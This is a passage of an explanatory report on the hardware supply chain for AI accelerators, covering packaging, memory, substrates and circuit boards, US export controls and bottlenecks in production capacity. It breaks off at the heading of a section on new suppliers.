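# Packaging and circuit boards for AI accelerators: export controls, concentration and the cost of reshoring

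## What an AI accelerator needs besides its processor

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Companies such as Nvidia sell it as a package, a flat module a few centimetres across that holds the processor beside its own memory. Public debate about who can build such hardware has mostly concerned the processor and the factories that can print its circuits. But to work, the processor also needs fast memory, a package that joins the memory to it, a small dense board at the base of that package, and a larger circuit board that brings in power and carries signals to the rest of the machine. A few companies, most of them in East Asia, make these parts, and the United States and China have both come to treat such supplies as something a government can grant or withhold.

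### From wafer to server

Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 accelerator, for example, starts as a pattern that TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, repeats across a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres wide. Machines test the finished wafer and cut it into separate pieces called dies. Epoch AI, a research group that models the cost and supply of AI hardware, estimates that a B200 uses two dies of about 800 square millimetres each, and that 40% to 70% of dies that size work. Testing and cutting take one to four weeks, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the notes to its dataset on chip components.

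An accelerator's memory comes from a different company than its processor. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies that sits close to the processor and feeds it data quickly. Vertical wires through the silicon connect the stacked dies to a logic die underneath, as *Cost-Aware cHBM-Array Accelerator for LLM Decoding* (2026) describes. A B200 accelerator has 192 gigabytes of HBM.

TSMC then joins the pieces by a method it calls CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. It places the processor dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer whose fine wiring connects them. In the main version of CoWoS, the interposer is silicon with wires but no transistors, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Expansion*. TSMC then mounts the interposer on the package substrate, a small dense board that spreads the fine connections out to a spacing an ordinary circuit board can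 match. A Blackwell package measures 81 by 75 millimetres and holds two processor dies and eight memory stacks, according to I-Connect007's *Inside the AI Hardware Boom*. This goes far beyond the traditional purpose of packaging, which Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made* describes as protecting a chip from corrosion and damage and giving it connectors.

Packaging, final assembly and testing take about eight weeks, and the memory has to be on hand before they begin. A package that fails its tests is an expensive loss, because nobody can recover its dies and memory. Epoch AI's cost model for the B200 uses a range of 5% to 35% for the share of packages that fail.

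Packages that pass testing go onto a printed circuit board, along with the hardware that delivers their power. The board maker starts with laminate (sheets of resin-soaked glass cloth faced with copper foil) and presses, drills, etches and plates it into layers of wiring. AI servers need the more demanding high-density interconnect (HDI) boards, which have very fine lines and laser-drilled holes, according to Schild (2025), in *Testimony Before U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*. Schild runs the Printed Circuit Board Association of America, which wants federal money for American board makers. His statement that semiconductors cannot operate without boards is true, but it also supports the association's case for that money.

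The last step is assembling the server. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) names Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet among the contractors that assemble and test its final products. The supply chain is harder to trace at this stage. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) attributes this to the large number of components, and places server assembly in Asia, the United States and countries near the data centres, such as Mexico.

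### Why a cheap part can matter as much as a dear one

The processor dies get most of the political attention but are among the cheaper parts of an accelerator. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts memory at $2,900, packaging at $1,100 and the dies at less than 15% of the total. Epoch AI also estimates that, across the accelerators of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon at the end of 2025, memory accounted for 63% of component spending, packaging for 15%, logic dies for 13%, and everything else, including the substrate and power hardware, for about 10%. These figures are modelled because the companies publish few of their costs, and the memory share could be anywhere from 54% to 73% if all the estimates are off at once.

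Cost shares say little about what happens when a part runs out. Extra memory cannot stand in for a missing substrate. Economists call such goods complements, and when a product needs them in fixed proportions, output equals the smallest available quantity:

accelerators = min(dies, memory sets, packages, substrates, boards)

The numbers below are invented. Each quantity is given as the number of accelerators it could supply, so 200 B200 dies count as 100 because each B200 uses two. "Packages" means capacity on the packaging line.

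| Case | Dies | Memory sets | Packages | Substrates | Boards | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 90 | 80 | 60 | 95 | 60 |
| Twice the dies | 200 | 90 | 80 | 60 | 95 | 60 |
| 20 more substrates | 100 | 90 | 80 | 80 | 95 | 80 |
| 40 more substrates | 100 | 90 | 80 | 100 | 95 | 80 |

Doubling the supply of the most advanced part adds no accelerators. Twenty more substrates add twenty accelerators, but packaging then becomes the limit, so further substrates add none. Epoch AI's B200 estimate implies a gross margin of about 80%, and hence a selling price near $32,000. If a substrate cost $100 (again an invented figure), the first twenty extra substrates would cost $2,000 and allow $640,000 of additional sales. Losing ten boards at the starting point would not reduce output. Scrap increases the number of parts needed. If one package in five fails, finishing 80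 accelerators takes 100 sets of dies and memory.

The tightest constraint appears to have moved from packaging to memory between late 2024 and late 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the same four designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024. As TSMC raised capacity from about 39,000 to 66,000 wafers a month over the following year, their share fell to 84%. Their share of the world's high-bandwidth memory rose from roughly two thirds through 2024 to 97% at the end of 2025. Any single quarter's figure is uncertain, as Epoch AI warns, but the direction fits what suppliers reported at the time, with SK Hynix and Micron sold out of memory for the year.

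The four designers had more room to obtain extra processor wafers, because they used only about 10% of TSMC's advanced logic capacity in 2025 and could try to outbid phone makers and other customers for more. For high-bandwidth memory, there were almost no other buyers to outbid. Even so, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* lists logic wafers, along with packaging and memory, as one of three main bottlenecks since 2023. Substrates and boards are not on that list, but the dataset does not track them separately, so their absence does not show that they were plentiful.

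The minimum rule holds best over weeks or months. Given longer, companies run down stocks, redesign products and find new suppliers. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, of which $3.8 billion was raw materials. Grunewald and Phenicie describe an alternative to the large interposer, the embedded bridge (EMIB), which links dies through small pieces set into the package. These adjustments take time. Nvidia reports that it has faced lead times of more than twelve months and lists delay in qualifying a new subcontractor among its risks. It also reports that trouble with any one component has already had wider effects on revenue. In a shortage, a company with $32,000 at stake can pay many times the usual price for a $100 part and outbid buyers who need it less, but under an effective ban it cannot legally buy the part at any price.

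### How export controls work

An export control is a rule that forbids sending a good, technology or service abroad, or requires a government licence to do so. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the system for goods with both civilian and military uses. Most trade needs no licence. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, a brief from early in the decade, reports about $22.6 billion of exports to China in controlled categories, 97.9% of which went without a licence.

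The bureau works from two kinds of list. The Commerce Control List, which covers items, gives each one a classification number and, often, a technical threshold. In October 2022, as *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) recounts, the bureau created number 3A090 for high-performance AI chips that met several conditions at once. Thresholds encourage companies to design products that fall just below them. Nvidia reduced the speed of the links between its A100 chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. A year later the bureau stopped using link speed as a test and controlled the A800 through other measures.

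The other kind of list covers buyers. The Entity List names foreign companies and people whose activities the US government considers contrary to its security or foreign policy, and exporters need a licence to supply them. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) points out that the list has a weakness, because a listing applies only to the parts of a firm it names. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, sold its Honor phone business in November 2020. The bureau never listed Honor, which resumed dealing with American suppliers.

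Officials may judge licence applications case by case or start from a presumption of denial, so a licence requirement is not always a ban. They can also change their minds. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market under the earlier limits. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. In August the government licensed some H20 sales, and officials said they expected at least 15% of the revenue, though they published no regulation requiring it. By the time of its annual report, Nvidia had earned about $60 million under those licences. A company planning a factory or a stockpile has to allow for swings of this size.

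The foreign direct product rule is the most important export control for packaging and circuit boards because so much of the work happens outside the United States. The rule dates from 1959, according to the law firm Akin Gump, and it extends US jurisdiction to certain goods made abroad with American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Direct Product Rules* explains the version the bureau wrote for Huawei in 2020, which sets two conditions. First, the foreign-made good must be the direct product of specified US technology or software, or must come from a plant that was itself produced with that technology or has a major component that was. Second, the maker must know that a designated company will buy the good, use it or otherwise take part in the deal.

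A wafer that a Taiwanese factory makes on American-designed machines for a designated Chinese customer needs a licence from Washington, even if it never enters the United States and no American company sells it. The bureau applies the rule to unfinished wafers as well as finished ones, and says that testing equipment can also bring a product under it. A separate test is based on US content. Nagpal, in *Decoding the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR)*, gives the usual threshold as 25% of a foreign-made good, or 10% for countries under sanctions. Neither test covers a supplier that uses no American machines, software or inputs, so Washington has to persuade that supplier's own government to act.

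### From processors to everything around them

American export controls first targeted companies, especially Huawei, and then, in October 2022, advanced processors and the tools for making them. Policymakers paid special attention to lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto a wafer with light, because so few firms make the machines. In September 2023, Huawei released a phone with a processor more advanced than the controls were meant to allow. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made it on older lithography machines by splitting each fine pattern into several coarser exposures, according to *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

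Engineering limits also drew attention to the parts around the processor. CSIS argues that the early rules overlooked the "memory wall", the gap between how fast a processor can calculate and how fast memory can supply it with data. It compares 25 gigabytes a second for traditional memory with 3,350 for high-bandwidth memory. The second figure is the total for a whole accelerator, so the comparison overstates the gain per stack, but there is still a real gap. Packaging has also become more important. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) says that it determines bandwidth, power use, heat and how many expensive dies end up in a working product. The Congressional Research Service warns that a company cut off from the newest chips by export controls might package several older ones together to recover some of the lost performance.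 In 2024 the United States extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory and packaging tools.

Circuit boards drew attention later, mainly for commercial reasons. In November 2026 the Global Electronics Association, the industry's trade body, issued an alert titled *Growing Shortages Across the PCB Supply Chain Threaten the Next Wave* (2026). The association expects no meaningful relief before mid-2028, according to Evertiq's *PCB shortage could rival 2021 chip crisis, industry association warns* (2026). It represents companies that gain when governments worry about boards, so its forecast needs checking against prices and delivery times. China, meanwhile, has responded to American export controls with its own, on gallium, germanium and rare earth magnets.

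This raises three questions. The first is whether a shortage of these parts could stop AI production, or whether stocks, redesign and rival suppliers would fill the gap before it did much harm. The second is, if a shortage could stop production, which countries could use that against which others. Many foreign factories rely on American technology, China controls much of the circuit board supply, and companies in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan control much of the supply chain in between, so a country that threatens to cut off supplies may face a similar threat in return. The third is what it would cost to make the parts at home. Substrates and boards are a small share of an accelerator's cost, so even a large premium on them might barely raise its price. But someone would still have to build the plant, wait for customers to approve its output, and find the film, glass cloth and copper foil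 to run it.

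## Engineering evidence: how an accelerator is packaged

A shortage is more likely to stop accelerator production if manufacturers can't easily substitute one part or method for another. Substitution is difficult in packaging because the parts are heated repeatedly and sealed in resin. A manufacturer therefore has to show that a new substrate or packaging line works with the rest of the package before risking expensive memory on it.

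### CoWoS, step by step

The interposer starts as a blank silicon wafer. TSMC etches narrow holes about a tenth of a millimetre deep, lines them with an insulator and fills them with copper to form vertical wires called through-silicon vias. It then prints a few layers of horizontal wiring on top, with lines much finer than a circuit board can carry but much coarser than those in a modern processor.

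A lithography machine can expose only 26 by 33 millimetres at once, about 860 square millimetres. The industry calls this area a reticle, after the plate that holds the pattern, and uses it as a unit of package size. The two processor dies in a B200 nearly fill two reticles, and the memory needs more area, so TSMC has to print the interposer in several exposures and align the wires where the exposures meet.

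In the next step, called "chip on wafer", a machine places tested processor dies and memory stacks on the interposer wafer, lining up thousands of solder bumps, spaced about 40 micrometres apart, with matching pads. Heat melts the solder and bonds the parts. Liquid resin then flows into the gap under each die and hardens, protecting the bumps from stresses that could crack them. TSMC moulds more resin around the dies and grinds the top flat, exposing the silicon so that heat can escape.

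The copper wires still end inside the wafer. To reach them, TSMC turns the wafer over, fixes it to a temporary carrier and grinds away most of its thickness until the copper appears. It then adds larger solder bumps to that side, roughly 0.15 millimetres apart, and saws the wafer into separate modules.

The last part of the name, "on substrate", refers to attaching each module to its package substrate. This takes another round of heating and resin filling. A metal lid or stiffening ring goes on top and solder balls go underneath. A tester can run the processor and memory together at full power through their final connections only after these steps.

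Blackwell accelerators use CoWoS-L, a variant that replaces most of the silicon interposer with resin and copper wiring and keeps small pieces of silicon only where dies need very fine connections. Epoch AI prices CoWoS-L at $17,000 per wafer and the all-silicon version, CoWoS-S, at $12,000. It puts CoWoS-S yields (the share of packages that work) at 95% to 99%. CoWoS-L yields started lower, but a change to a mask, one of the plates that carry the circuit pattern, fixed the main problem in late 2024.

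### Why a late failure is expensive

Suppose a package holds two processor dies and eight memory stacks, and each of the ten placements succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.99^10, or about 90%. If the success rate per placement rises to 99.5%, that chance rises to about 95%, and about half as many packages fail.

High yield is harder to achieve as packages grow, because each added die or memory stack is another placement that can fail. TSMC plans a 14-reticle package for 2028 with around ten large processor dies and 20 memory stacks, which would take about 30 placements, according to TrendForce's *TSMC's 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026). The figures below are illustrative and leave out every other step that can fail.

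| Success rate per placement | Good packages, 10 placements | Good packages, 30 placements |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 74% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 86% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% |

TSMC appears to be well past the first row. TrendForce reported that in August 2026 Jun He, TSMC's vice president for advanced packaging, put yields on the 5.5-reticle package at 98% to 99% across several customers' products. If ten placements were the only source of failure, a 98% yield would mean one bad placement in about 500. Keeping that yield with 30 placements would mean one in about 1,500. Jun He's range implies a failure rate of 1% to 2%, well below the 5% to 35% in Epoch AI's cost model for the B200. But he was describing a newer product, and he runs the business that makes it. TrendForce also gives no breakdown by step, so his figures may not include losses after the module is attached to the substrate.

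The cost of a failure depends on when it comes to light. If TSMC finds a broken wire in an interposer before placing any dies, it loses one interposer. If a substrate cracks after the module is attached, TSMC loses everything above it. On Epoch AI's B200 estimates, that means about $2,900 of memory and perhaps $900 of processor dies. At a 90% yield, the scrapped dies and memory add about $420 to the cost of each good package, and at 98% about $80. (These sums run slightly high, because Epoch AI already adds an allowance for scrap to its component costs.)

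When memory is sold out, the manufacturer cannot replace the eight stacks in a failed package. Each failure then means one fewer accelerator to sell, which is a greater loss than the purchase price of the stacks. This gives manufacturers a strong reason to keep using a substrate they know works, even when another supplier has a cheaper one available.

### Bridges and panels

Intel's embedded bridge, EMIB, connects dies through small silicon bridges in the substrate instead of a large interposer. The substrate maker cuts a shallow cavity for each bridge, sets the bridge in it and covers it with more insulating film. Each die has closely spaced bumps over the bridge for signals to the neighbouring die, and more widely spaced bumps elsewhere for power and all other connections. A newer version, EMIB-T, adds vertical wires through the bridge so that power can come straight up from below.

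TrendForce reports that Intel says EMIB-T can support packages of more than six reticles now and more than 12 by 2028. *台积电法说会*, 张's Chinese account of TSMC's October earnings call, reports that chief executive C.C. Wei said the company's packages in mass production were five reticles in size and that he thought no other company could match that. The two claims can both be true, because Intel was describing what its method allows and Wei was talking about volume production.

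AMD's elevated fanout bridge puts the silicon bridge above the substrate instead of inside it. Resin holds the bridge in place, and copper pillars around it carry power and slower signals down to the substrate. The substrate needs no cavities, so more companies can make it. AMD introduced the method in 2021 with its MI200 accelerators but continued to depend on TSMC's packaging lines. Epoch AI lists AMD's more recent accelerators as using CoWoS-S and estimates that they took about 55,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025.

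EMIB is therefore the more likely source of relief, and Wei has welcomed it. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he said that "our packaging capacity is so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He added that an alternative would help TSMC sell more processor wafers. He had a commercial reason to welcome one. Packaging brought in slightly over 10% of revenue in 2025, according to TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), so losing a packaging order matters less to the company than losing a wafer order.

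EMIB moves the hardest work from the interposer into the substrate. If good substrates are the scarce part, more EMIB capacity will not produce many more accelerators. Outsourced packaging firms can add capacity without a design change by taking over steps such as attaching modules to substrates. Wang (2026) reported in July that TSMC's outsourced packaging partners were expanding (*TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*).

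Panel packaging addresses a different problem, which is that large rectangles fit badly on a round wafer. A square interposer of 14 reticles would measure about 110 millimetres on each side. Only three fit on a 300-millimetre wafer, leaving about half of it unused. A rectangular panel of 510 by 515 millimetres, a common size in substrate factories, has 3.7 times the wafer's area but holds 16 interposers, more than five times as many.

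TSMC calls its version CoPoS, replacing the "wafer" in CoWoS with "panel". In April, TSMC (2026) was building a pilot line and expected production "a couple of years later", with large CoWoS packages remaining the main supply until then. CNA's *台積電：正開發其他先進封裝方案 再1年左右成熟才可量產* (2026) reports that Wei said in July that other packaging options in development needed about another year to mature before mass production could start. That sounds sooner, but he may have meant different methods. On either timetable, panels will not add to supply in 2026.

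### The substrate, and why it warps

A package substrate has a stiff core of glass cloth and resin with copper on both faces. The manufacturer drills holes through the core, plates them with copper and adds layers on each side. For each layer, it presses on a sheet of build-up film, a resin filled with fine particles of silica, and bakes it. It drills holes down to the wiring below with a laser, cleans and roughens the surface with chemicals so that copper will stick, and deposits a very thin coat of copper over everything. It then masks the areas between the intended wires, plates thicker copper into the gaps in the mask, strips the mask and etches away the thin coat that was under it.

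A substrate for a large accelerator can need eight or more such layers on each side. They are added one at a time, so a fault in the last layer ruins all the work underneath. Larger substrates also reduce output, because fewer fit on a panel. A panel of 510 by 515 millimetres holds 36 substrates of Blackwell's size (81 by 75 millimetres), but only 16 that measure 120 by 120 millimetres. If the larger design also has twice as many layers, a factory limited by its layer-building equipment makes less than a quarter as many substrates as it would of the smaller design. Demand for substrate capacity can therefore rise much faster than the number of accelerators.

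Larger packages also bend more. Silicon expands by about three parts per million for each degree of warming, and an ordinary substrate by 12 or more. Solder locks the two together when it sets at a little over 200 degrees Celsius. As they cool, the substrate would shrink much more than the silicon if it were free to. At the edge of a 5.5-reticle module, about 35 millimetres from the centre, the difference would be around 0.07 millimetres, nearly half the distance between the larger bumps. The solder prevents the layers from sliding past each other, so the package bends.

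For a gentle curve, the height of the bow is roughly the curvature times the square of the length, divided by eight, so a package twice as long bows four times as much if the materials and thickness are the same. Bumps at the corners can then lose contact, while others squash together and short-circuit. According to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*, analysts asked about warping and heat on the company's April call, and Wei said he was confident of overcoming both.

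Manufacturers can reduce the bow with a thicker core, a stiffening ring or materials that expand less. Low-expansion glass cloth expands about half as much as ordinary glass cloth, and in the core it limits the expansion of the resin and copper around it. Very few companies make this cloth. A substrate maker that ran out could use ordinary cloth in the same design, but the substrate would bend differently and customers would have to test it again.

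Substrates built to the same specification can still behave differently. According to Wallstreetcn's *TSMC's "Mr. CoWoS"* (2026), Jun He said that customers had begun buying substrates from several suppliers to secure enough, and that differences in how the substrates expand and bend made TSMC's process harder to control. He also said that above three reticles, every component has to meet car-industry quality standards to keep failures at an acceptable level. TrendForce reports that TSMC now publishes its requirements six quarters before mass production so that suppliers can develop their parts in parallel. A second supplier therefore protects against a cut-off mainly when a company has started qualifying it a year or more ahead.

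### Which part limits output

In July 2023, SemiAnalysis called CoWoS the main limit on accelerator output and expected the shortage to last until the middle of 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the packaging shortage did not begin to ease until the second quarter of 2025.

Epoch AI has published two sets of estimates for all of 2025. Its headline finding is that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used over 90% of both CoWoS capacity and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of advanced processor wafers. In its more detailed model, the shares are about 87% for packaging, 90% for memory and 10% for wafers. The two models make different assumptions, for instance about whether a processor die leaves the factory 16 or 10 weeks before the finished product ships. Both rely on analysts' reports of CoWoS capacity, because TSMC does not publish it. The differences in assumptions are far too small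 to explain why the wafer share is so much lower than the other two.

A high share does not by itself prove a shortage, though. The four designers' share of memory rose partly because American export controls shut out Chinese buyers. Customers' behavior is better evidence of a memory shortage. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) cites reports that large customers offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the lithography machines. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to continue through 2027. A lower share can also hide a shortage of one type of packaging. In mid-2025, stocks of CoWoS-S built up while CoWoS-L remained tight for Blackwell, so some of the apparently spare capacity was of little use to Nvidia.

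Epoch AI's estimates stop at the end of 2025. The evidence for 2026 is mostly statements by TSMC's executives, who have named different parts as the constraint at different times. In January, Wei said cloud companies had told him that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck". He was answering a question about electricity, and he went on to compare chips with turbines, racks and cooling. Because he did not separate wafers from packaging, his remark does not necessarily contradict Epoch AI's view that wafers were the least binding of the three constraints.

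In April, an analyst told Wei that customers still saw wafers as the biggest constraint. Wei answered that he expected supply to stay very tight and that TSMC was adding three factories for 3-nanometre chips, according to TSMC. Epoch AI had also predicted that wafer supply would tighten, because Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, moves to the 3-nanometre process. 张 reports that by October TSMC had decided to build another 3-nanometre factory in Taiwan, with production due in the first half of 2028.

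TSMC's executives gave different accounts of packaging supply within a month. Wei said in July that packaging was limiting customers' growth. On 11 August, Jun He said that TSMC had nearly doubled CoWoS capacity in each of the past three years and was "getting very close" to meeting demand. According to TrendForce, he named memory and substrates as the bottlenecks. Five weeks later, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that packaging was still in short supply, as were wafers from TSMC's two newest generations.

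The two executives may have been describing the same small gap. Wei was explaining why customers might turn to Intel, and a lack of capacity is a more comfortable reason to give than a better Intel product. Jun He was speaking at a conference for companies that build servers, and he attributed the remaining problem to other suppliers. Packaging supply can also look adequate because something else is scarce. A designer that cannot get memory has no use for more packaging capacity. Demand is also uncertain. According to TSMC, Wei said in July that his customers' forecasts added up to more than he believed, though each was given honestly.

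The speed at which each supplier can expand is a better guide to which limits will last. TSMC raised its CoWoS capacity by about 70% during 2025. It says a wafer factory takes two to three years to build and another one or two to reach full output. Packaging shortages should therefore ease before wafer shortages do. However, measuring packaging capacity in wafers overstates the progress as interposers grow, because a wafer holds ten square interposers of 5.5 reticles but only three of 14 reticles.

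The evidence for a substrate shortage is weaker. Wallstreetcn reports Jun He's view that it could be second only to the memory shortage in the coming years. He is well placed to judge, because TSMC mounts its modules on other companies' substrates and sees when deliveries fall short. But his ranking is a forecast, and nobody has published figures for substrate capacity and use to compare with Epoch AI's figures for the other parts.

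## Engineering evidence: how an AI server's circuit boards are made

Circuit boards contain much the same materials as package substrates, but they are larger and their wiring is coarser. Many factories can make simple boards, but an AI server needs boards with dozens of layers. A fault in any layer can ruin the whole board, so far fewer companies can supply these boards in quantity.

### From laminate to tested board

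The board maker cuts laminate into panels and covers the copper on both faces with a light-sensitive film. A laser draws the wiring onto the film, which hardens where the light hits it. Chemicals remove the soft film, etch away the copper it covered and strip off the hardened film, leaving a layer of wiring on each face. Cameras check both layers against the design, because nobody can repair a wire once it is inside the board.

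For a board with many layers, the maker stacks these panels with copper foil on the outside and sheets of prepreg (glass cloth soaked in half-cured resin) in between. A hot press melts the resin and then cures it, bonding the stack into one panel. The layers stretch and shrink by slightly different amounts in the press, so the maker has to predict these changes and adjust each layer's pattern in advance, or the wires will not line up.

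The maker then drills holes through the panel and plates their walls with copper, as in a package substrate. These plated holes, called vias, connect wires on different layers. The maker images and etches the outer faces, covers them with a protective coating that leaves only the solder pads bare, and finishes the pads with a metal such as gold or tin to prevent tarnish. Finally, probes test the connections for breaks and short circuits. *Computing Capabilities*, a list of services from the American board maker TTM, includes a Kelvin test, which measures resistance precisely enough to reveal a via with too little copper inside.

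TTM told CNBC in June 2026 that boards have between 1 and 140 layers and cost from a few dollars to $100,000. CNBC's story, republished by the trade site EMSNow as *Hidden beneath AI chips, Chinese-made circuit boards raise national security concerns*, gives a production time of up to six months. These ranges cover all kinds of boards, including military ones, so the top figures may not be typical of AI servers. The six months may also include mounting the components.

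### What an AI server demands of its boards

Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack now entering full production, links 72 Rubin accelerators so they can work as one machine. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), a study for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the rack's main boards. The numbers below follow from its account of 18 compute trays, with four accelerators each, and nine switch trays.

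| Board | Number in a rack | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Strata | 36 | Carries two accelerators and one central processor |
| Orchid | 72 | Carries network chips at the front of a compute tray |
| Midplane | 18 | Connects the Strata boards to the boards at the front |
| NVLink switch board | 9 | Carries four chips that pass data between accelerators |

That makes 135 boards, not counting smaller ones for power and management. Published layer counts differ. TrendForce's *Rubin's Cableless Architecture and ASIC High-Layer HDI Designs Push PCBs to the* (2025) gives 24 layers for the switch board and up to 104 for the midplane and network boards. Three months later, Chu and colleagues put the switch board at 32 layers. Liao (2026), in *The AI-Driven High-End PCB Supercycle*, cites industry estimates that the main compute board had 16–18 layers in the H100 generation and has 26 in Rubin. Nvidia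 has not confirmed these figures.

Rubin also uses circuit boards for connections that Blackwell racks made with cables. Those cables were easy to damage during assembly, so Nvidia replaced nearly all of them with the midplane and longer boards. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said this cut the time to assemble a compute tray from two hours to five minutes. However, signals between the processors and the network chips have to cross about 500 millimetres of circuit board.

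A board weakens fast signals more than a cable does. Part of the loss occurs in the resin and glass around the wire, which absorb energy from the signal's electric field. Two properties determine how much: the dielectric constant (Dk), which also sets how fast the signal travels, and the dissipation factor (Df), which measures how readily the material turns the signal into heat. The loss in decibels is approximately

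loss = 91 × frequency in gigahertz × length in metres × Df × √Dk

The links across the Rubin tray carry 64 gigabits a second per lane, at a frequency of about 16 gigahertz. Over half a metre of ordinary laminate, with a typical Dk of 4.2 and Df of 0.02, the signal loses about 30 decibels, which leaves a thousandth of its power. Over the same distance in a good low-loss laminate, with a Dk of 3.2 and a Df of 0.0015, it loses about 2 decibels and keeps nearly two thirds of its power.

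The copper adds to the loss. At 16 gigahertz, most of the current flows within half a micrometre of the wire's surface, so even slight roughness lengthens its path. Chu and colleagues report that Rubin's main boards use smoother foil and better grades of laminate than Blackwell's. Vias, or plated holes, also reflect some of the signal back if they continue past the layer where the signal leaves them. Board makers remove the unused length with a second, wider drill, a step called backdrilling.

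The same boards carry very large currents. A Strata board draws about 4,800 watts, compared with 3,000 for its Blackwell equivalent. Nvidia supplies it at 50 volts, so it needs 96 amperes rather than the 400 it would need at 12 volts. Because the power lost on the way rises with the square of the current, this reduces the loss by a factor of 17. The chips run at about one volt, so converters on the board step the voltage down, and an accelerator drawing 2,300 watts then needs roughly 2,300 amperes. Most of Strata's extra layers are thick copper sheets that carry power.

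Large packages also need a flat board. A common industry limit lets boards with surface-mounted parts bow by 0.75% of their length. Across an 81-millimetre Blackwell package that would be 0.6 millimetres, about the height of a solder ball, so a board for accelerators has to be much flatter. The tolerance may tighten further with CoWoP, a proposed design that Liao describes. It would remove the package substrate, which is scarce, and mount the interposer on the circuit board, but board makers would have to match much of a substrate's precision over a far larger area. Nvidia has reportedly studied the idea, though nobody has confirmed plans for production.

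All this takes more material. AI server boards have three to five times as many layers as conventional designs, according to a market analysis by the board suppliers Starteam Global and Würth Elektronik, reported in Evertiq's *PCB material shortages intensify as AI infrastructure absorbs laminate capacity* (2026). For boards of equal size, that implies roughly three to five times as much laminate. The area of high-end board also grew about 2.3 times between the last Blackwell rack and Rubin, according to an estimate by Chu and colleagues. If layer counts rose too, the amount of material grew by more than that.

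### Why HDI boards use up factory capacity

A hole drilled through a whole panel takes up space on every layer, even those it does not connect. HDI boards save this space with microvias, tiny holes that usually run only from one layer to the next. The laser that drills them can reach only the outermost layers, so the maker builds outwards from a core, one pair of layers at a time, as with a package substrate.

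Engineers describe the result with a formula such as 6+12+6, meaning a 12-layer core with six more layers on each side. Victory Giant, a Chinese supplier to Nvidia, was among the first companies to mass-produce this type of board, according to its 2026 share prospectus, *Global Offering*. The core goes through the press, drills and plating line once. The panel then goes through all three again for each of the six added pairs of layers, making seven passes. An ordinary 24-layer board can need only one. A factory that switches to HDI therefore makes far fewer boards on the same machines, which is what Schild meant when he told a congressional commission that HDI is "organically capacity erosive".

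Victory Giant's accounts show the same effect. Between 2024 and 2025, its HDI sales fell from 647,000 to 551,000 square metres, while HDI revenue rose almost fivefold. The company says it shifted capacity to boards with more build-up stages. Its average HDI price rose from RMB 2,351 to RMB 13,475 (about $1,900) per square metre, compared with RMB 1,394 for ordinary multilayer board.

Production cost, which is price minus gross profit, is a better guide than price to the work involved in making a board, because scarcity raises prices. By this measure, Victory Giant spent about RMB 7,600 per square metre making HDI board in 2025 and about RMB 1,050 making ordinary multilayer board, a ratio of about seven to one. Some of the difference comes from more expensive materials, so the ratio overstates the extra machine time.

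Losses also compound from stage to stage, as they do in packaging. Liao lists misaligned layers, warping, uneven resin flow and inaccurate drilling among the risks of each pressing. If 97% of boards survive each of six build-up stages, about 83% (0.97^6) survive all six, so the factory has to start 120 boards to finish 100. If the faults appear only in the final electrical test, the factory runs 720 build-up passes, rather than 600, to get 100 good boards.

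Small differences in skill at each stage therefore add up. Gao (2026), in *China Circuit Board Makers at the Chokepoint of the AI Race*, says Taiwanese makers' yields often exceed 90%, and mainland Chinese makers are 10 to 15 percentage points behind on the most complex boards. Over six stages, a 90% yield requires about 98.3% success at each stage, and a 78% yield requires about 96%. Gao gives no source for his figures, and the gap may not apply to the strongest mainland companies. Victory Giant earned a gross margin of 43.5% on HDI in 2025. That margin would be hard to earn while scrapping a large share of its output, unless customers were paying enough to cover the waste.

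In July 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia's next rack design, Kyber, had slipped by more than a year to 2028 because one circuit board, the midplane, was so hard to make. The rack would link 144 accelerators. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) describes the midplane as three 26-layer sections pressed into a single 78-layer board of nearly a square metre. It would replace more than 20,000 cables. Nvidia replied, "Our roadmap is intact", but did not say whether it meant the original dates. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s Kyber AI rack slips to 2028* relies on the same SemiAnalysis report, so it does not corroborate the delay. If the report is right, accelerators could still ship in the existing rack, but customers would have to wait for the larger system.

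### Why a new supplier takes time

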